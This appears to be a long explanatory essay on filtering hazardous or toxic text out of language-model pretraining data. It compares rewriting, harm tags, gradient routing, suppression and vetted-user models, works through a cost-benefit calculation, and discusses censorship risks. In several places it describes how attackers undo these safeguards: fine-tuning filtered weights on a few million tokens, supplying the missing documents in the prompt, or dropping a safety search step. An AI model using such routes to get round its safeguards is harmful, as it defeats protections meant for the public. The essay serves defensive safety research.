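Maini and colleagues found that their model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw data. They also tried putting the harmful documents back in altered form. An 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 on the researchers' harm scale of 0 to 5, using formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The new versions were supposed to keep the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive. The researchers used documents scored 4 or 5 to generate conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics.

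The last addition was a special tag placed at random points in unsafe passages. A model trained on the tagged text learns to predict the tag where text is harmful. As the model generates text, a modified search can then discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after safety training and further fine-tuning on school mathematics. It also gives the average score on nine standard benchmarks and the scores on three of them. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

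| Training data | Complied with harmful requests | Benchmark average | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| Tags added | about 8% | not given | not given | not given | not given |

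The first step is small enough that chance could explain it, but the fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is probably too large for that. Tags seem to work only if the model sees them in pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced them in fine-tuning instead, the model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests. Some of the benefit of tags may come from the modified search, which anyone running an open-weight model can leave out.

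Maini and colleagues report no loss of performance on standard benchmarks. The average supports this, but it can hide changes on individual benchmarks. MMLU scores of 27% to 29% are barely above chance, so they couldn't have fallen much. Scores on TriviaQA, the most direct test of whether rewriting keeps the facts, fell by about two points. The final drop on GSM8K is about 30 of its 1,319 problems. With nine benchmarks, one drop of that size could be luck, but a developer who cares about mathematics should check it.

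The paper is also inconsistent about needless refusals. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but a later test on 300 harmless requests found none.

Rewriting can omit or change facts. In one of the paper's examples, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions three victims. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and child about a picture "from a long time ago". The excerpt in the paper leaves out the place, the year and the number of victims. It also describes people hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention.

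The method takes a lot of compute relative to training a small model. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. By that rule, writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues also scored their data with a 7-billion-parameter model. If they scored all 600 billion tokens this way, the scoring took over a third more compute than the training. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, writing and scoring together would add less than 3% to the training compute.

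Rewriting works better for toxic language than for hazardous knowledge. Rewriting a page about racism can remove the abuse and keep the history. But if a paper explains which mutations let a flu strain spread through the air, a rewritten version that keeps those facts is still hazardous, even with a warning added.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

During training, the program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. In ordinary training, a virology paper can change weights throughout the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes so that text on a chosen subject mostly trains a reserved part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training. According to Shilov and colleagues, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024.

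Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology from their Wikipedia models. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. When an article carried a biology label, the whole network predicted its text, but training updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The network trained normally on all remaining text.

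This last group includes any biology the labels missed, such as a paragraph on enzymes in an article about brewing. By the time the model trains on such passages, the reserved weights already specialise in biology, so the passages mostly change those weights rather than the ordinary ones. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. It would explain why the ordinary weights in their bilingual experiment learned so little from unlabelled Spanish, even when it made up as much as 40% of the Spanish text.

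An attacker had to fine-tune the masked model on 92 million tokens of biology to bring its biology loss back to the unfiltered model's level. A model trained with the wide filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, needed the same amount, and one trained with the narrow filter needed 85 million. A model that had unlearned biology after pretraining needed only 13 million.

For medicine, chemistry and earth science, the masked model's loss was between those of the two filtered models, so its slowdown was between the narrow filter's 1.08 and the wide filter's 3.0. A developer whose priority is protecting neighbouring fields would still do better with the narrow filter. Masking is attractive because it raised biology loss more than either filter did. On general subjects, it wasted 5% or 6% of compute (the paper gives both figures), whereas both filters slightly improved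 performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the shared weights and the virology module make the prediction together. Every batch updates the module, but only some batches, about half in the main experiment, also update the shared weights. A developer can lower that fraction to isolate virology better, though the model then learns it less well.

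They measured performance by compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. This is roughly the inverse of the slowdown, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of about 2. The most detailed comparison used children's stories sorted by topic and models with 26 million parameters. The researchers treated four topics as restricted and averaged results over five versions of the model, each of which kept at most one of those topics. The last column shows the effect of brief fine-tuning on the removed topics.

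| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Shared model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the margin of error. Their results were also close at 800 million parameters, where the restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and at sizes up to 5 billion. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at those sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the virology it was meant to keep did not fit the trend, which the researchers attribute to GRAM's settings.

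When researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so GRAM removed far more. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives this tolerance of missing labels as one of its main reasons for preferring routing. However, the researchers removed labels at random, and a real classifier's errors are likely to be systematic. Absorption may not work if the module was never trained on a labelled example of a topic. Roland and colleagues list systematic errors as an open question.

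GRAM used a fifth of filtering's training compute in these experiments because filtering required training five separate models. A developer who wants only one filtered model would save no compute by using GRAM. They would also have to maintain a more complicated training system and train with extra modules, which enlarge part of each layer by up to 10%. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

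It is also unclear how much ordinary biology knowledge a model keeps when its virology module is removed. Roland and colleagues average results on web text, general scientific papers and code into a single score for general performance, so a decline in biology could easily go unnoticed. They measured prediction loss rather than answers to questions, and don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation. Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

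### Training against the target

Filtering stops a model from learning from the removed documents, but the model can still learn some of the subject from other documents. Glarou and Jaggi therefore also train the model against the most medical of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent, which makes the actual next token in those documents less probable. They call the combined method suppression during pretraining.

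The table compares it with other methods at 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns show the rise in task loss over an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needs to bring the model's loss on medical articles back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Biology ÷ medicine | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
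| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.35 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.33 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 0.14 | 2.09 million |

Per unit of medical loss, suppression did less than half as much damage to biology as either filter alone, but in absolute terms it did more than the document filter. It lowered the probability of a typical correct token by 45% in biology, compared with 36% for the document filter, and by 15% in general subjects, compared with 3%. For a developer who was satisfied with what the document filter removed, the only benefit of suppression's greater damage to biology would be more resistance to attack.

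The ratio may also overstate how well suppression works. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to give medical words low probabilities, so some of the rise in medical loss could reflect that training rather than missing knowledge. A high loss can be misleading, since unlearning raised medical loss the most but an attacker could undo it with 0.15 million tokens. Suppression lasted longer, but after extended fine-tuning on medical articles, the suppressed model did about as well on medical questions as the token-filtered one.

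The choice of test matters at least as much. In the smallest models, suppression had a ratio of about 0.26 on exam questions. On running text, the same models' biology loss rose 1.11 times as much as their medical loss, so by that measure suppression harmed the neighbouring field slightly more than the target. The comparison at 1.03 billion parameters also depends on settings, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering there than in the smaller models. At 521 million parameters, the two methods did almost equal damage to biology (0.70 and 0.72).

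An implementation detail can ruin the method. Training programs keep running averages of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi keep separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used one shared set in a model with 113 million parameters, the rise in loss on biology abstracts went from 0.57 to 25.6, while loss on general web text changed by only 0.01. A developer who monitored only general loss would not notice that the model had become useless for biology.

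Classifier mistakes do more harm here than in plain filtering. If an immunology textbook is wrongly selected for suppression, the model is trained against what the book teaches, whereas plain filtering would only leave the book out. Glarou and Jaggi limit this risk by selecting documents for suppression only from the top-ranked 5% of the corpus, although the filter removes 20%.

One suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones adds about 2% to training compute if the batches are equally large. With suppression, an attacker needs about 20 times as much text as with document filtering. That is still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, so suppression is only a small obstacle to an attacker who has the weights and a collection of medical papers.

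### Keeping the knowledge for specialists

If no method separates virology from useful biology well enough, the developer can maintain two models, a filtered one for everyone and one with the missing knowledge for vetted users such as vaccine researchers. To avoid pretraining the second model from scratch, the developer can copy the filtered model and continue training the copy on the removed text.

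Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered 3-billion-parameter protein model's lost performance on viral proteins for less than 80 dollars of chip time. The added training did a little damage elsewhere. At 650 million parameters, it raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins. After later fine-tuning on laboratory measurements, the restored 3-billion-parameter model came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's correlation score on viral proteins.

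A vaccine researcher might therefore lose very little by using a restored model, though language models could behave differently. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining works less well than including it from the start. In the children's story experiment, separate fine-tuned copies did very well on the topics they kept but worse than filtered models on general stories. This was partly because Roland and colleagues gave all the copies together no more compute than one ordinary model, which left less for general training. At 800 million parameters, the copies performed about as well as filtered models.

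The low cost of restoration is also a weakness if the filtered weights are public, because an attacker with the same sequences could restore the model about as cheaply as the developer could.

For a closed model, running the second version may cost more than training it. A full copy needs its own hardware even if only a few laboratories use it. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a shared model, avoid most of this cost. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, adapters closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but performance fell when several were active at once. GRAM's modules combined without this loss, so four modules could provide 16 versions of one model, including one for a laboratory that needed both virology and cybersecurity.

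A developer could also leave the weights unchanged and give vetted users a database of virology papers. A search program would find relevant passages and add them to the prompt. The developer would pay for longer prompts but not for more training, and could withdraw a user's access at any time. O'Brien and colleagues have shown that filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt, but they were studying this as an attack. Their results don't show whether the answers would be good enough for a specialist. A model that never learned the basics of a field may also misread its papers or miss the connections between them.

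The database is a safeguard only if its contents are hard to find elsewhere, because anyone who can download the same papers can put them into the public model's prompt.

None of these arrangements helps a student who asks the public model an innocent question about immunology and gets a worse answer because of the filter. To help that student, the developer would have to restore benign biology knowledge to the public model, perhaps with replacement text, or attach a database of ordinary textbooks that everyone can use.

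### The methods compared

The sizes in the last column are for language models unless the table says otherwise.

| Method | What it preserves | What it costs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign replacement text | The field's share of training, but not topics found mainly in deleted documents | Finding suitable text, or repeating it | 6.9 billion parameters, without an isolated test |
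| Rewriting, refusals and tags | Average benchmark scores and many facts, including hazardous ones | Scoring the corpus and generating about 100 billion tokens | 1.7 billion |
| Selective gradient masking | More of the neighbouring fields than a wide filter, less than a narrow one | 5% or 6% of compute on general subjects | 254 million |
| GRAM | General performance close to filtering, with restricted subjects in removable modules | Up to 10% more active weights in part of each layer, and a more complex system | 5 billion |
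| Suppression during pretraining | More biology per unit of medical loss than filtering, but less biology in total than document filtering | About 2% more training compute, and some general performance | 1.03 billion |
| Second model for vetted users | The target knowledge, for those users only | Further training and separate hardware, or adapters | 800 million for full copies, 5 billion for adapters, 3 billion for protein models |
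| Reference database for vetted users | Access to facts, without changing the weights | Longer prompts and control of access | 6.9 billion, tested only as an attack |

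## Weighing the loss against the benefit

Developers of large models have published few figures on what filtering cost them, and the accounts they have given point in different directions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

Anthropic investigated filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Jerry Wei, who works on the company's safeguards, explained why in a 2026 post on X. Removing only the text directly related to such weapons had a relatively small effect on models' abilities in those fields, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that more research might improve the results, but that making a model truly unhelpful to a weapon-maker would probably mean removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the model much less useful to scientists. He preferred Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests and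 answers and which the company can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

Wei gave no figures. O'Brien replied that Wei hadn't said how much benign biology the filtered models lost for a given drop in dangerous ability, or whether the filter was a simple word list or a pipeline with several stages. Wei also hadn't said whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with benign ones, or whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or with practical tasks designed by experts. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

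The post and the work of Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues' filter removed a third of a model's above-chance score on weapons questions without significant harm elsewhere, but the unfiltered model had very little knowledge of weapons to begin with. A much stronger model could lose a third of that knowledge and still have enough to help someone, which would be a failure by Wei's standard.

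OpenAI filtered the training data of the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to the model card, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, with an emphasis on hazardous biology. A researcher Fortune interviewed complained that companies reveal little about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly over copyright worries. O'Brien has mentioned negative results from OpenAI, which he found hard to reconcile with the positive results from his own group and from Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to filter suggests that it found the loss acceptable, but nobody outside the company can tell what the loss was without scores for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

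### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has been more open about one of its models, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It introduced the model in October 2026 and released the weights in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at breaking into software as it scaled up post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

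Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores of 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for DeepSeek's rival open model.

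These four percentages correspond to 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one. Even if the models differed on only those two tasks, that result is no more surprising than two coin tosses landing the same way. The effect could be real, but this test is too small to establish it.

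The improvement over K3 is much larger. The unfiltered version solved twelve more tasks than K3, and the released model, trained without the security material, solved ten more. Most of the gain apparently came from general training in coding and other long tasks, or from security material that the removals missed. If general training was the main cause, a developer could remove much more security text and still produce a model that is good at hacking.

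The comparison also doesn't test pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in the main stage of pretraining.

It is harder to determine how much the filtering hurt ordinary programming. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%. But K3.1 Pro also had much more reinforcement learning, so filtering could have lowered its score by several points and still left it above K3's. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, a Korean summary of the release, also lists gains over K3 in finance and business tasks, but these combine the same two effects. The unfiltered version's score on the same coding tests would be more informative, and Moonshot could have measured it because it had that version.

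### A break-even calculation

A developer with its own measurements can weigh them against the expected benefit of filtering. It would start by estimating how much each of three kinds of loss matters.

The compute slowdown estimates the general loss, which is the extra compute needed to bring the filtered model back to its former level on subjects far from the filter's target. The adjacent loss is how much less useful the model becomes to people in neighbouring fields. The controllability loss is the extra work the developer must do because the filtered model is harder to manage. After a virology filter, this might be additional refusal training to stop the model inventing answers. After a toxicity filter, it might be collecting more human-labelled examples of abuse.

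A developer can count the same loss twice by adding the cost of repairing it to the value users lose if it isn't repaired. Suppose a filter causes a slowdown of 1.08 in biology. Training the whole model for 8% longer would repair roughly that much damage, at a cost of $16 million on a $200 million run. If the lost biology capability is worth only $15 million to users, the developer should leave it unrepaired and count the loss as $15 million.

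The benefit of filtering is the reduction in expected harm beyond what existing safeguards achieve. If filtering has a total cost of *C* and the harm is valued at *H*, filtering breaks even when it lowers the probability of that harm by *C* / *H*.

All the figures in the following example are invented. A developer plans to release the weights of a model that costs $200 million to train. Filtering out dual-use virology carries a compute penalty of 1%, or $2 million. Over the model's lifetime people will use it for biology and medicine in ways worth $300 million, and the filter reduces that value by 5%, or $15 million. For simplicity, the controllability cost is zero. The developer wants to help prevent an engineered epidemic, and values the harm from one at $100 billion. The break-even reduction in probability is

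($2 million + $15 million) / $100 billion = 0.00017

or 1.7 in 10,000. If the filtered model also needed $3 million of additional refusal training, it would be 2.0 in 10,000.

To judge whether the filter achieves this, the developer also needs to estimate the probability that the model will contribute to such an epidemic with only the developer's other safeguards in place, and the share of that probability that the filter would remove. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000 and the filter would remove 30% of it. The filter then lowers the probability by 3 in 10,000, which is worth $30 million, and the net benefit is $13 million.

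The next step is to vary each input across the range that the developer considers plausible while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Central value | Range | Net benefit across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute penalty | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | +$15 million to +$5 million |
| Value lost in biology and medicine | 5% | 1% to 15% | +$25 million to −$17 million |
| Share of the risk that filtering removes | 30% | 5% to 60% | −$12 million to +$43 million |
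| Value placed on the epidemic | $100 billion | $10 billion to $1 trillion | −$14 million to +$283 million |
| Probability without the filter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | −$17 million to +$283 million |

The decision depends most on the probability of an epidemic without the filter, closely followed by the value placed on the epidemic. Experts could reasonably disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand, whereas matched runs can narrow the compute penalty to within a few per cent. The penalty is also too small to change the decision anywhere in its range, so spending months refining the estimate would not help a developer decide.

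Measuring the loss in biology deserves more effort. With the other inputs at their central values, the net benefit disappears once the loss reaches about 9% of the value of the model's biology uses. The developer therefore needs tests that can distinguish a 5% loss from a 9% loss, and a way to convert test scores into value. A tutor that gives 3% more wrong answers might remain almost as useful to students, or it might lose their trust altogether. Exam scores alone can't show which would happen, so it would make sense to ask working biologists to compare the filtered and unfiltered models on their own tasks.

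No experiment can measure the probability, so the developer can instead calculate how high it must be for filtering to be worthwhile. With the other inputs at their central values, the threshold is a probability of about 1 in 1,800 without filtering. People who study biological weapons may find it easier to judge whether the true probability is above or below that threshold than to estimate it.

### What the sum leaves out

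The $15 million covers only the losses users would notice. It leaves out, for example, a vaccine delayed two years because the model couldn't help with viral vectors. Any one model is unlikely to lead to such an advance, but the epidemic is also unlikely, and it would be inconsistent to count the epidemic and ignore the advance. If filtering lowered the probability of a medical advance worth $100 billion by 2 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $20 million. That is more than the other costs combined, and it would turn the net benefit of $13 million into a net loss of $7 million. Wei had this sort of loss in mind when he wrote that it wasn't clear whether the reduction in risk outweighed the help that models give to the life sciences.

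Some research would also reduce the harm that filtering is meant to prevent. A model that understands viruses well might help detect an outbreak or design a treatment, so a filter that makes an epidemic less likely could also make it worse if it happened anyway.

The losses and benefits of filtering do not always fall on the same people. The developer bears the compute penalty, and its users bear most of the loss in biology. Everyone benefits from the reduced risk, including people who have never used the model. A developer that considers only its own profits will filter too little, because it would not have to pay for a $100 billion epidemic.

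The calculation also leaves out how much easier it is to correct unnecessary filtering than a dangerous release. A developer that filters and later concludes that the danger was exaggerated can train the model further on the removed text, which took little compute in the experiments with protein models. But once it has released unfiltered weights, it can do nothing about the copies if it later concludes that they are dangerous. This is a reason to filter an open release in close cases, and to publish a restored version later if the evidence is reassuring.

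### Open and closed weights

Suppose the developer in the example keeps the weights private instead. It can then put classifiers between the model and its users, which Rathi and Radford point out is possible only for developers who control access. If the classifiers stop 95% of the misuse that would otherwise lead to an epidemic, the probability of an epidemic without filtering falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. Filtering lowers that probability by 30%, or 0.15 in 10,000. This reduction is worth $1.5 million, but filtering still costs $17 million.

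This explains much of the apparent disagreement between Wei and O'Brien. Wei was writing about a closed model with several other safeguards, while O'Brien's experiments concerned open-weight models. O'Brien wrote in his reply that the loss from filtering closed models is open to reasonable debate only because they have those safeguards.

However, classifiers protect a closed model only while they are running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months. The chats were with contractors, not the public, so the added risk may have been small. But suppose the classifiers in the example, which stop 95% of misuse, were off for a tenth of the relevant traffic. The share of misuse that got past them would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and the benefit of filtering would almost triple. Pretraining filtering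 doesn't depend on anything being switched on after training. It would also offer some protection if someone stole the weights, whereas the classifiers would offer none.

For an open-weight model, the benefit of filtering also depends on which other models are available. By Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model was slightly better at exploiting software than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker deterred by Moonshot's removals could have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead. Under its stated principle, Moonshot accounts for such alternatives by considering only whether a release would extend what is already possible. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. But closed models are a poor baseline for open weights, because closed models come with monitoring and can be withdrawn. And if every developer reasons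 that a rival's model is just as dangerous, none will filter, even though filtering by all of them might have reduced the risk considerably.

### How long the ignorance lasts

The share of the risk that a filter removes depends largely on how many would-be attackers can restore the filtered knowledge to the model. In the example, if 80% of the risk came from groups with the skill, data and computing power to do so, filtering could remove at most 20% of the risk, for a net benefit of at most $3 million.

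The evidence on durability varies with the kind of model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted long fine-tuning, while the AI Security Institute concludes that filtering in protein models is not necessarily durable. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. According to Maiwald and colleagues, other researchers later improved some of the model's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the protection survived.

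Filtering has some value even if it only delays misuse. An open-weight model may be among the best available for only a few months, and a filter that delays misuse for most of that time could prevent much of the harm specific to that model. But the delay ends for everybody as soon as one group restores the knowledge and publishes the result. A developer should therefore base its estimate of the delay on the most capable group that might share its work, rather than on the typical user.

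Methods that make knowledge harder to restore would increase the benefit. Glarou and Jaggi found that their larger models gained more resistance to fine-tuning for the same increase in loss on ordinary text. This is encouraging, but their models were far smaller than those developers release.

O'Brien has become less optimistic about filtering as a defence for open weights. In 2026 he wrote that his group's paper had presented filtering too favourably, and that he worried companies were treating it as a complete solution. In 2025 he had thought that a model would add little for an attacker who already had the relevant documents and could simply read them. He changed his mind partly because AI agents help him enormously in his own work, even though he knows how to program. An attacker who understands the material might benefit in the same way from a model that can do the work.

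### Models that can look things up

A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember a fact to use it. Wei expected this to make filtering pretraining data less effective as models do more of their own research. He reported that Anthropic had also tried filtering search results, but that this didn't give enough assurance.

Some people go further and argue that filtering is unnecessary. To stop a model from looking up dangerous information and using it, a developer needs either a model that refuses or a monitor that intervenes. In their view, such a safeguard, if it worked, would also stop the model from using dangerous information it remembered.

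That holds only if the other safeguards are nearly perfect. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts, any protection filtering gives against the other 10% still matters. Lookup also doesn't fully replace knowledge, since some hazardous information is hard to find and a model that lacks knowledge of a field may search for the wrong thing. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content complements filtering when an attacker supplies the information in the prompt. None of the combinations they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

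Filtering removes a smaller share of the risk when a model can look up the missing information. A developer can estimate that share by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and the same realistic tasks, and having experts judge the results. If the gap between the models is large on WMDP-Bio but small on these tasks, the task gap is the one to use. The comparison would also show how much benign biology search restores, since a student can look things up too. Search may therefore reduce the loss of benign knowledge as well as the benefit of filtering.

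### How many people need the field

Detailed virology matters a great deal to a few thousand laboratories but hardly at all to most chatbot users. O'Brien has suggested that this makes the trade-off easier than it looks, because a developer can give those laboratories a separate model. In the example, suppose a version for vetted users cost $3 million and recovered $12 million of the $15 million lost in biology and medicine. The total cost of filtering would fall from $17 million to $8 million, and the break-even reduction would fall from 1.7 to 0.8 in 10,000.

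Computer security is a harder case because ordinary programmers need to know how attacks work in order to write safe code, and programming is one of the main uses of models. If the adjacent uses were worth $3 billion instead of $300 million, the same 5% loss would cost $150 million, and the break-even reduction would be about nine times as high. Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open models also help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. An effective security filter would remove some of that help. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it yields one model with one fixed set of abilities, and the description fits best where defenders and attackers need the same knowledge.

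### A different sum for toxic language

A toxicity filter usually aims to prevent many small harms, so the developer can measure its benefit by counting how often the finished model produces abuse in normal use, with and without the filter, rather than by estimating the probability of a single disaster. The developer can then decide how large a loss it would accept to avoid each instance of abuse.

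The benefit of filtering has to be measured after post-training, when it could even be negative, as Li and colleagues' experiments with 4chan text suggest. For models with open weights, the measurement would also have to include abuse of copies that people run without the safeguards.

Filtering can do most of its harm to a few people. Suppose a filter slightly improves the model for 99% of users but makes it much worse at understanding the dialect of the other 1%. The total effect might be positive, but the developer could still reasonably reject the filter as unfair. Reporting the loss separately for each group makes it possible to debate whether the filter is fair.

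### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter that can remove virology from training data can also remove accounts of a massacre. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods developed to make AI systems safe are also becoming better tools for censorship and manipulation. They rate pretraining filtering as the hardest of these methods to misuse, because it requires control of the training pipeline and a great deal of computing power. But they also consider its effects the deepest, since a model can't bring up what it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

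Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese AI companies already begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. They also cite evidence that Western models give censored answers when someone writes to them in Simplified Chinese. The developers may not have intended this, because the Chinese text available for training already reflects government control. A filtered corpus can affect every model trained on it, even if the developer who filtered and published it meant well.

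The properties that make filtering attractive as a safeguard also make it worse as censorship, because users can't jailbreak a model to get information it never learned. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view in which jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, much as private networks let people get round internet blocks.

One reply is that governments have other means of censorship. China already keeps Western models out of the country, and a state that can do this gains little from a better classifier. This is persuasive for simple facts and names, which a keyword list can remove without any help from safety research, but less so for viewpoints. Ball and Hackemann note that model-based filters can remove more abstract ideas than keywords can, and that better language models are making such filters easier to build. Research on hazard filters also helps make them easier to build.

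Courts and laws might also restrain such misuse, at least in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann answer that this depends on states being willing and able to enforce the rules, even against foreign models, and that many countries have no such rules. They add that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a company that chose to slant its own model.

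They don't want alignment research to stop, because they think unprotected models would do serious harm. They ask for independent audits, a variety of competing models, and standard tests for suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation. Those tests would also be useful for safety filters. A developer could publish what its filter targets and the share of text it removed from each subject, without releasing the hazardous documents. Outsiders could then check whether a filter described as covering dual-use virology had also removed articles about a government's handling of an epidemic.
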